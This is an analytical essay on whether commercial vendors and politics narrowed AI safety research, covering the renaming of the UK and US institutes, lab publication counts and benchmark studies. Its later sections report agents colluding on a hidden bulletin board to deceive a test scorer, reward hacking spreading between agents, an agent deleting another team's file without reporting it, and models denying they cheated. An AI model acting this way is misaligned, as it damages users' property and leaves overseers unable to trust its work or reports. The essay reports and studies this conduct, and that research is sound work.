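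However, most of the main categories came from academic research. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) traces poisoning attacks to a 2006 study of software that learned to recognise computer worms, and reports more than 11,000 papers on attacks of this kind since 2021. So the first of the four steps, in which a vendor names the problem, doesn't fit this case well, because the vendor's employees helped to organise names that researchers were already using.

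The paper also openly discusses the limits of what vendors sell. It warns that many defences are adopted without proof because they seem to work in practice, and that they may fail against new attacks. It suggests that developers treat a model as an untrusted part of a larger system, which a company hoping to sell more filters would have little reason to insist on.

The taxonomy covers only attacks. Vassilev and colleagues explicitly leave out failures with no adversary, such as inaccuracy, so the taxonomy also excludes an agent that cheats on its task without any outside prompting. They include "misuse enablement", in which a user gets past restrictions set by the system's owner, but that category does not cover a model that gives dangerous help to anyone who asks.

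This is a sensible boundary for a document about attacks, and NIST doesn't present it as a definition of safety. NIST describes the document as voluntary and without legal force, but intends it to inform other standards and guides. A committee that used the taxonomy as its checklist for "AI safety" would adopt the exclusion too, probably without discussing it.

### Scale AI as an official tester

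In February 2025 the US AI Safety Institute, a part of NIST, chose Scale AI as the first outside company authorised to evaluate models on its behalf, according to FedScoop's *US AI Safety Institute taps Scale AI for model evaluation*. The institute and the company would design the tests together. Developers of any size could then have Scale AI test their models and decide whether to share the results with the institute. Until then the institute had tested only models from large developers. It had signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024.

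Scale AI argued that governments would otherwise have to build expensive testing facilities that still couldn't meet demand. It said the institute would use the evaluation data to inform standards and policies. The arrangement gave Scale AI, which had lobbied for more "test & evaluation", a direct part in deciding what the government measured. The company might also be testing models built by customers who buy its training data.

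It proposed tests in mathematics, reasoning and coding. Developers like to advertise these abilities, and Scale AI said that developers could use the results to improve their models' performance. Coding skill does bear on the risk of cyber-attacks, but nobody can tell from a good mathematics score whether a model is safe. If the partnership had produced only tests like these, it would have been a fairly clear case of an official safety body adopting a vendor's idea of what to measure.

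Its first published benchmark, DualChem, was quite different. Released in October 2026, it is meant to help government agencies judge the risks of AI models in chemistry, as FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports. The government had already listed chemical weapons among its testing priorities, so it may have influenced the vendor rather than the other way around. Martin describes an earlier case in which his agency paid companies for technical work "that the market wouldn't provide". Testing for chemical weapons is a good candidate for such work, since few businesses would pay for it to protect their own chatbots.

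### Two institutes change their names

Four days after the Paris AI summit opened in February 2025, Peter Kyle announced that the UK's AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. In the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, he said the institute's work "won't change", while his department said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The UK Parliament's later statement *AI Security Institute* (2025) reconciled these claims by saying that the new name reflected priorities the team had always had. Kyle told Parliament that his department was addressing bias through other programmes, and that the new name matched what the public expected of such a body.

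Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, disagreed. In The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, he objected that the government had cut bias from the scope of its AI institute after promising that the institute would tackle such harms. Both accounts may be partly right. Staff who had always spent most of their time on weapons and cyber-attacks could carry on as before, while people harmed by biased software lost a commitment they might have used to hold the government's institute to account.

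The American change took longer. In March 2025 NIST told scientists who worked with its institute to remove references to "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from their objectives, according to Biometric Update's *As Trump's AI deregulation, job cuts sink in, industry gets spooked*. In June the institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, complained in his department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". The centre would be industry's main point of contact in the government and oppose "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad.

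Observers disagreed about how much had changed. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, thought the institute's core mission continued under a new name. Carvao (2025), in *Renaming US AI Safety Institute about priorities not semantics*, saw a shift from reducing long-term risk towards innovation, speed and competition.

### Whether vendors or investors were behind the new names

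Some of the new official language resembles what a16z had asked for. Midha wanted regulators to put AI security before safety, and Casado wanted policy based on evidence. Lutnick's department told CAISI to concentrate on "demonstrable risks". AI companies and their investors also stood to gain from a government body that opposed regulation of their products abroad.

That shows a stake and a shared vocabulary, but not that anyone in the market asked for either name. Neither government credited a vendor or investor with the idea, but we would expect that even if one had suggested it privately. Letters, meeting records or an official's recollection would be much better evidence. The British announcement included a new agreement with Anthropic, but the agreement concerned the use of AI in public services, and Anthropic is a frontier developer with its own interest in safety testing.

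Politics is a simpler explanation. Axios' *How AI safety is dying in government* (2025) attributes White House AI policy to innovation, national security and competition. At the Paris summit, Vice President Vance said that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future of AI, and within days Britain announced that its AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. The timing suggests that British ministers may have wanted to stay close to Washington, although they didn't give that as a reason.

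### What the institutes dropped

In the official documents, the new remits do not give attacks on deployed products priority over catastrophic risks. We might expect that priority if vendors had written the remits to suit themselves.

| | United Kingdom | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Dropped | Bias and freedom of speech | "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" in partners' objectives |
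| Risks named after the change | Chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud, child sexual abuse | Cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical weapons |
| Risks from the models themselves | Named | Not named for American models |
| New emphasis | Crime, through a team with the Home Office | Foreign AI systems and international competition |

Both governments moved away from bias and fairness, which are present harms, and kept their focus on weapons that could kill on a mass scale. This is nearly the reverse of what Midha and Webster wanted in 2024. It is also a loss for Gebru and other researchers who had argued for putting present harms first. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* (2025) criticised the British change for turning towards defence and national security, a complaint about the state's priorities more than the market's.

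The two countries differ most on loss of control. Kyle told Parliament that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from malicious users, and the AI Security Institute's 2026 investigation of Mythos 5 dealt with risks from the model itself. The institute now describes its mission as giving governments "a scientific understanding of the risks posed by advanced AI", which is broad enough to include loss of control. Lutnick's list for CAISI mentions backdoors and covert behaviour only in adversaries' systems. The list of demonstrable risks begins with "such as", so it doesn't rule out work on American models that misbehave, and NIST's 2026 request for information covered them. But a future director could drop the subject without changing the remit.

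CAISI's later agreements are the clearest evidence that a government can use the language of security and still test for catastrophic risks. In May 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before release, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. It had also renegotiated its earlier partnerships to match the new administration's policies. The announcement refers to "national security" without listing particular weapons, but Lutnick has instructed the centre to cover cyber, biological and chemical risks in such tests. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, some on unreleased models. Developers often supplied versions with reduced safeguards or none, so that evaluators could see what the model itself could do.

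SB 1047 would have required this kind of model-level testing, although here developers take part voluntarily. Most vendors sell something different, since a business that buys a guardrail wants to know how its chatbot behaves with the guardrail on.

The emphasis within "security" could still narrow. In August 2026 the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing advanced models, weeks after rogue agents broke into companies' systems. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes it as a framework for testing the models' ability to hack. The White House had still not published the text in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), so outsiders could not check whether it also asked developers to test for biological and chemical risks.

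## Whether the market narrows the problems practitioners work on

A list of risks or a new name for an institute can affect what people test for, but neither shows how practitioners actually spend their time. The suspicion that commercial money narrows their work rests on three premises:

1. Practitioners go where the jobs and funding are.
2. Commercial money favours problems that have paying customers.
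3. Money from other sources doesn't make up the difference.

If all three are true, problems without customers should lose people until hardly anyone studies them. Different data would test each premise.

| Premise | What would support it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Practitioners follow money | Researchers change topic soon after a new employer or funder appears | Researchers keep their topics, and employers hire those who already suit them |
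| Commercial money favours problems with customers | Companies publish and build most where it improves sales | Companies put a lot of work into problems nobody pays them to solve |
| Other money doesn't make up the difference | Topics without customers lose people across the whole field | Grants and public jobs replace the people that companies hire away |

A topic's share of researchers can also fall without fewer people working on it. Suppose 100 of a field's 1,000 researchers study bias, and the field then grows to 3,000, of whom 200 study bias. The share has fallen from 10% to under 7%, but twice as many people now work on the subject. The field gives bias relatively less attention while still covering the same range of problems.

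### What three frontier developers published

The most direct evidence on the second premise comes from counting what companies publish. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) found 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They included only research on building AI systems that are unlikely to pose large-scale risks from misuse or accidents, and put each paper in the category that fitted it best.

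| Area | What researchers try to do | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Enhancing human feedback | Train models on people's judgements, even of work that people struggle to check | 31 |
| Mechanistic interpretability | Translate a model's internal numbers into concepts people understand | 19 |
| Robustness | Keep a system working properly on unusual or hostile inputs | 10 |
| Safety evaluations | Test for dangerous abilities and tendencies | 9 |
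| Power-seeking tendencies | Detect and curb attempts to gain power or resources | 3 |
| Honest AI | Make models report their beliefs accurately | 3 |
| Safety by design | Build systems with guarantees, such as formal proofs | 2 |
| Unlearning | Remove dangerous abilities from a model | 2 |
| Model organisms of misalignment | Create a model with a known fault, such as deceptiveness, and study it | 1 |
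| Multi-agent safety | Prevent harm from AI systems interacting with each other | 0 |
| Controlling untrusted AIs | Limit the damage a misaligned model can do | 0 |

Human feedback and interpretability account for 50 of the 80 papers. A standard measure of such concentration is 1 divided by the sum of the squares of each category's share of the papers. Nine equal categories would score 9, and these counts score about 4.2, so the papers were roughly as concentrated as if the companies had divided them equally among four topics. A single count can't show a trend, but a lower score in a repeat count with the same categories would be a sign of narrowing.

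Delaney and colleagues also considered how each kind of research might help a company's reputation, its compliance with regulation, and the usefulness of its products. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which adjusts a model towards answers that people rate highly, began as a safety technique, but it also makes chatbots much more helpful. Debate, in which two AI systems argue in front of a human judge, might one day help people supervise systems cleverer than themselves, but it is a long way from improving a product. Delaney and colleagues therefore expected companies to concentrate on techniques that would benefit them sooner. They also thought companies had less reason to curb power-seeking, because an agent that pursues its goals less persistently may be worth less to customers.

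That supports the second premise, but sales are a weaker explanation for interpretability, which came second in the count even though its benefits to customers are indirect. Anthropic wrote about two-thirds of the interpretability papers, and Delaney and colleagues suggest this may reflect the company's history and values more than any general corporate incentive.

The count leaves out research that companies kept private. It probably understates research on robustness, because a company that publishes its defences may help attackers. The study also excludes bias, privacy and most harms from products already in use, so it can't show whether developers neglected them.

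### What has changed in the areas with few papers

In 2024, Delaney and colleagues named three areas they expected to progress slowly without outside money or effort: model organisms, multi-agent safety and safety by design. They thought companies had few incentives to work on them and were unlikely to gain many more incentives.

The incentives for multi-agent safety have since changed. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test in July 2026, they were working together. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that should have stayed isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board, looking for ways to deceive the test's automatic scorer. After such an incident, a developer has a reason to study how agents influence each other, if only to protect its reputation.

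Researchers now study reward hacking, which means cheating on a task to pass an automatic check, on a large scale. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six frontier models. Among agents that could see a teammate's successful cheat, 94% cheated too, though they rarely did so when working alone. After an AI reviewer rejected the cheat, 34% of agents still cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

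These results matter to sellers and buyers of monitoring software because a product might catch an agent cheating and reject its work but leave that work in a shared record, where other agents can learn from it. A business could reasonably want a tool that also removes the rejected work, so research on a problem that companies had not published on by 2024 may now lead to something they can sell.

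Faisal reports that Anthropic also published research in August 2026 on models that learned to cheat during training and later misbehaved in more serious ways. This resembles work on model organisms. These examples suggest that the 2024 forecast was too pessimistic about model organisms and multi-agent safety, but they can't show how much of the companies' work now goes into either. Measuring that would take a new count, which should also cover safety by design.

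### Companies compared with universities

Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, used a much wider definition of safety, which includes harms from products already in use. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI written between January 2020 and March 2025 at five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. They used a language model to help pick out 1,178 papers on safety and reliability and sort them into eight categories. A paper with four authors, two of them at OpenAI, counted as half a paper for OpenAI.

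Companies devoted a larger share of their papers to safety and reliability than universities did, about 16% compared with 12%. But the companies concentrated on alignment and on testing and evaluation, mostly before release. Research on ethics and bias was far more prominent at the universities.

Strauss and colleagues then searched titles and abstracts for words related to risky uses of AI. The last two columns below show their counts divided by each group's total number of papers, about 3,578 for universities and 1,527 for companies after adjusting for authorship.

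| Subject | University papers | Company papers | Per 1,000 university papers | Per 1,000 company papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 53 | 9 | 15 | 6 |
| Misinformation | 53 | 8 | 15 | 5 |
| Finance | 36 | 9 | 10 | 6 |
| Hallucinations and other errors | 28 | 24 | 8 | 16 |
| Persuasion, flattery, addictiveness and reward hacking | 16 | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| Advertising and hiring | 16 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
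| Audits and disclosure | 15 | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| Copyright | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Strauss and colleagues stress that only 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers dealt with any of these subjects. Companies published at twice the universities' rate on hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) and other errors, which customers notice and complain about. But they published at about a third of the universities' rate on misinformation, which mostly harms people who never bought the product.

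This is the best support either study gives for the second premise, but a keyword search is imprecise. A paper about using a model to forecast share prices counts towards finance, even if it has nothing to do with safety. The researchers classified only 18% of the finance papers and 26% of the medical papers as being about safety or reliability. Universities may write more about medicine simply because many have medical schools.

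Gaps in the data are a bigger problem for claims about influence. The collection is missing OpenAI's main paper on training models to follow instructions, whose roughly 13,000 citations would raise OpenAI's citation total by almost three-quarters. Strauss and colleagues also saw signs that companies and universities published less in 2024 than in 2023, with an especially steep drop at Google DeepMind. They cite reporting that the company may be holding papers back for competitive reasons. If so, a topic can disappear from published research while the company keeps working on it.

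They blame the pattern on both commercial incentives and an "x-risk" ideology that puts unlikely catastrophes ahead of everyday harms. These causes are hard to separate using alignment papers, because human feedback both improves a product and appeals to people who worry about catastrophe. They are easier to separate using papers on interpretability and hallucinations. Interpretability has little immediate sales value but matters a great deal to people who fear deceptive AI, while the reverse is roughly true of hallucinations. Companies published a lot on both topics, which suggests that both causes were at work.

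The two studies also reflect their authors' priorities. Delaney and colleagues set out to help funders reduce large-scale risks and excluded everyday harms. Strauss and his three co-authors all work for the AI Disclosures Project, and their main recommendation is that companies disclose more data about how people use their products.

### Developers and vendors leave different gaps

Critics usually say that vendors pay too much attention to attacks on deployed products and too little to the underlying models. Strauss and colleagues make nearly the opposite complaint about frontier developers. Both complaints can be right, because developers control training, while vendors usually work around a finished model.

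In the university comparison, for example, Strauss and colleagues found only four papers in their database on moderating and filtering model outputs. Yet guardrails, which do this, are the most crowded part of the vendors' market. Someone who counted only research papers would conclude that almost nobody works on filtering, and might conclude the same about alignment from counting only security products. Researchers and vendors together cover more problems than either group does alone, so each can specialise without narrowing the field.

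Some harms are still addressed by neither developers nor vendors. Strauss and colleagues found no company or university paper in their sample on the risk that people become addicted to chatbots or form relationships with them, although families had already sued Character.AI, which makes chatbot companions, over self-harm among teenagers. A company that profits from keeping users engaged has little reason to buy a tool that would make its product less engaging. This is an externality, which neither better research by the developer nor a better filter from a vendor would remove.

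Even so, the sample ends in March 2025, and work missing from it may have appeared since. To find out whether the whole field is narrowing, someone would have to use the same categories to classify several years of work from companies, universities, charities and governments. The two publication studies used different categories and definitions of safety, so comparing them can't show a trend.

### When a safety score mostly measures ability

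A field can also look broader than it is if some of its safety research would have happened anyway to improve products. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, looked for this in benchmarks, the standard tests that researchers use to score models. They worked in three steps:

1. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, such as mathematics and reading.
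2. They reduced these scores to one ability score per model, using a statistical method called principal component analysis. The method finds the single weighted combination of test scores that varies most between models. It captured 70.8% of the variation.
3. They checked whether ranking the models by ability gave the same order as ranking them by each safety benchmark.

The third step uses Spearman's rank correlation, 1 − 6Σ*d*²/(*n*(*n*² − 1)), where *n* is the number of models and *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks. Suppose four models rank A, B, C, D by ability and A, B, D, C by safety. The squared differences add up to 2, so the correlation is 1 − 12/60, or 80%. Identical rankings give 100% and opposite ones give −100%.

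| Benchmark | What it is supposed to test | Correlation with ability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Methods of supervising models on hard reading tasks | 89% |
| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday moral norms | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 79% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 33% |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Avoiding stereotypes | −37% |
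| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful behaviour in text games | −50% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −67% |

For comparison, the ability tests correlated with each other at an average of 67.5%. A developer could therefore expect to do better on the first four benchmarks just by training a more capable model. Ren and colleagues call presenting such a gain as progress in safety "safetywashing". They cite Google DeepMind, which reported results on an easier part of the BBQ bias test as a safety measure. That part correlated 77% with ability, and the test's designers had included it only for comparison. The last three rows are more worrying, because more capable models tended to do worse on them.

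A high correlation doesn't make an improvement worthless. If a more knowledgeable model gives patients fewer dangerous answers, they are safer, whatever the developer's reason for training it. Ren and colleagues argue that safety researchers should direct extra research to things that won't improve by themselves.

Another possible explanation for their figures is that the developers that spend most on making models capable also spend most on making them safe. Capability and safety would then rise together even if safety research caused all of the improvement in safety. The 26 models date from 2024 or earlier, so the percentages may be quite different for current models.

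Dan Hendrycks, one of the paper's authors, co-founded the vendor Gray Swan and gave up his stake in it that July. The paper criticises alignment and supervision research, which mostly happens at large laboratories, and favours goals that are separate from general ability. But the researchers published their code, so readers can check the correlations without trusting him.

The result raises doubt about the largest group of papers that Delaney and colleagues counted. If human feedback mainly makes a model better at pleasing customers, some of those 31 papers describe product development that a company would have paid for whether or not it was called safety research. However, Ren and colleagues tested benchmarks, not the papers themselves.

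Buyers can apply this finding when a salesperson says that one model is safer than another because it scores higher on a benchmark. They should ask whether it scores higher just because it is more capable. Comparing the same model with and without a guardrail mostly avoids this problem, because the underlying model is equally capable in both tests.

### A vendor that measures cheating

In December 2026 the vendor Gray Swan launched a public tracker, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, that examines models that misbehave on their own. A vendor would have little reason to study this if customers cared only about outside attackers. The tracker covers 17 benchmarks in nine risk areas, four of which Gray Swan classes as catastrophic: chemical, biological, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The other five include bias as well as security.

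Its reward-hacking test gives agents ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios and records how often they cheat. In one scenario, an agent that was supposed to free up storage deleted a large file that another team was using, then finished without reporting it.

| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
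| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Small differences in this table mean little. Faisal gives a margin of 1.2% to 7.8% for Opus 5.5, so it might not cheat much more than GPT-6.2 Astra. The gap between those two and the bottom of the table is far too large for that margin to explain.

Zico Kolter, a co-founder of Gray Swan, gave a commercial reason for testing whether a model pursues its users' aims. A company that runs a model for its own staff wants to know "there is reasonable alignment in there by default". So the second premise is wrong if it means that nobody will pay for such tests. Companies such as Goodfire also work on interpretability commercially. Delaney and colleagues had suggested that this might happen because a company that understands its models better can improve them more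 easily and explain their decisions to regulators.

The tracker is weaker evidence that customers pay for this work directly. Gray Swan says that it funds the public tests itself, and it also sells private evaluations to AI developers. The tracker may partly serve to advertise those evaluations, in which case customers who buy one kind of test would be indirectly funding the publication of others. Problems that attract no headlines would benefit less.

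Public bodies had also worked on cheating before the tracker appeared. In late 2025 NIST urged other evaluators to look for it in their test records. AISI then tested five frontier models on hacking tasks. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that most would not admit to cheating when asked. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, an online catalogue, lists 44 cases of agents acting clearly against their users' intentions. Gray Swan joined this work after others had found the problem, so public research may have helped create a market, rather than the market determining the research.

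Kolter also sits on OpenAI's board, according to *Red-Teaming after Mythos*, a Latent Space podcast interview with him and his co-founder Matt Fredrikson. OpenAI's models took the first four places in the cheating test. Gray Swan keeps its test questions private so that developers can't train on them, which is sensible but prevents outsiders from repeating the tests. It does publish its results and a conflict-of-interest policy. Its partner Nvidia is helping to develop 12 more benchmarks, yet Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL did worst on prompt injection. Attackers had a 94.3% chance of success within 15 attempts, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report.

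The tracker also allows a rough check for the problem that Ren and colleagues identified. Google's newest models were among the best at resisting prompt injection but middling on cheating. If both tests mainly measured general ability, the same models should have led both. But open models did poorly on both, so ability may still explain part of the results.

### Whether other money is independent

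The third premise is clearly too strong for catastrophic risk, because philanthropists spend hundreds of millions of dollars a year on problems that have few or no customers. The premise is more plausible for bias and misinformation, which the largest of these philanthropists mostly leave out of their AI safety grants. Universities produced most of the misinformation papers that Strauss and colleagues found, so money from other sources reaches that subject, but the study can't show whether it is enough.

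Some charitable money also comes from the AI industry. Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* discloses that this non-profit evaluator received 32% of its 2025 revenue from Anthropic employees and 6% from OpenAI employees. These were all unrestricted donations from the employees' personal wealth, and Transluce refuses money that would forbid it to study a subject. Whether a donation narrows research depends more on its conditions than on where the donor earned the money. An Anthropic employee who lets Transluce choose its own research may widen the range of problems people work on, even though the donation depends on Anthropic's success.

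Evaluators need access as well as money. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI are expanding their work with outside evaluators amid questions about the field's independence. A forum of evaluators has published minimum conditions for independent testing. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) argues that these conditions overlook pending job offers and can't stop a developer from using future access as leverage. Bak-Coleman worries that evaluators will soften their results. The same pressure could also affect which tests they propose, which would be much harder to notice because a test that is never proposed produces no results.

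### What would show that people follow the money

Gray Swan's public competitions are a small example of money directing effort. Fredrikson told Latent Space that many of the challenges come from the needs of the laboratories that sponsor them. The organisers set the targets and offer prizes, and thousands of people attack those targets. A public body can do the same. In spring 2025 a competition with AISI targeted 44 harmful behaviours and drew 1.8 million attempts for $171,800 in prizes, according to Gray Swan (2025). These competitions don't show that money changes people's careers, since a participant may spend only a few evenings on one.

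The careers of Gray Swan's founders suggest that the market could also narrow research without any researcher changing subject. Kolter and Fredrikson were already studying the weaknesses of machine-learning systems at Carnegie Mellon University before they had a company to sell protection against them. The market gave them more money and staff to pursue the same subject. If investors do this only for researchers whose subjects have customers, those subjects will grow faster than the rest.

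The publication studies can't distinguish this from researchers leaving their subjects for better pay. Both studies count papers, and neither includes researchers' own reasons for choosing their topics. Strauss and colleagues note that academics constantly move to company laboratories and back, but they didn't check whether those who moved changed topics. The first premise therefore remains unsettled, and so does the claim that the market narrows the field.

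Career histories would be the best evidence. Someone could follow researchers who finished their training in the same year, record what they studied before and after taking a job, and compare those who joined vendors, developers, universities and charities. They could also survey the researchers about what they would work on if every job paid the same. Job adverts are easier to collect, but job titles can mislead. A developer that advertises for an alignment researcher may mainly want someone to make its chatbot better at following customers' instructions, so anyone counting the adverts would have to read the listed duties.
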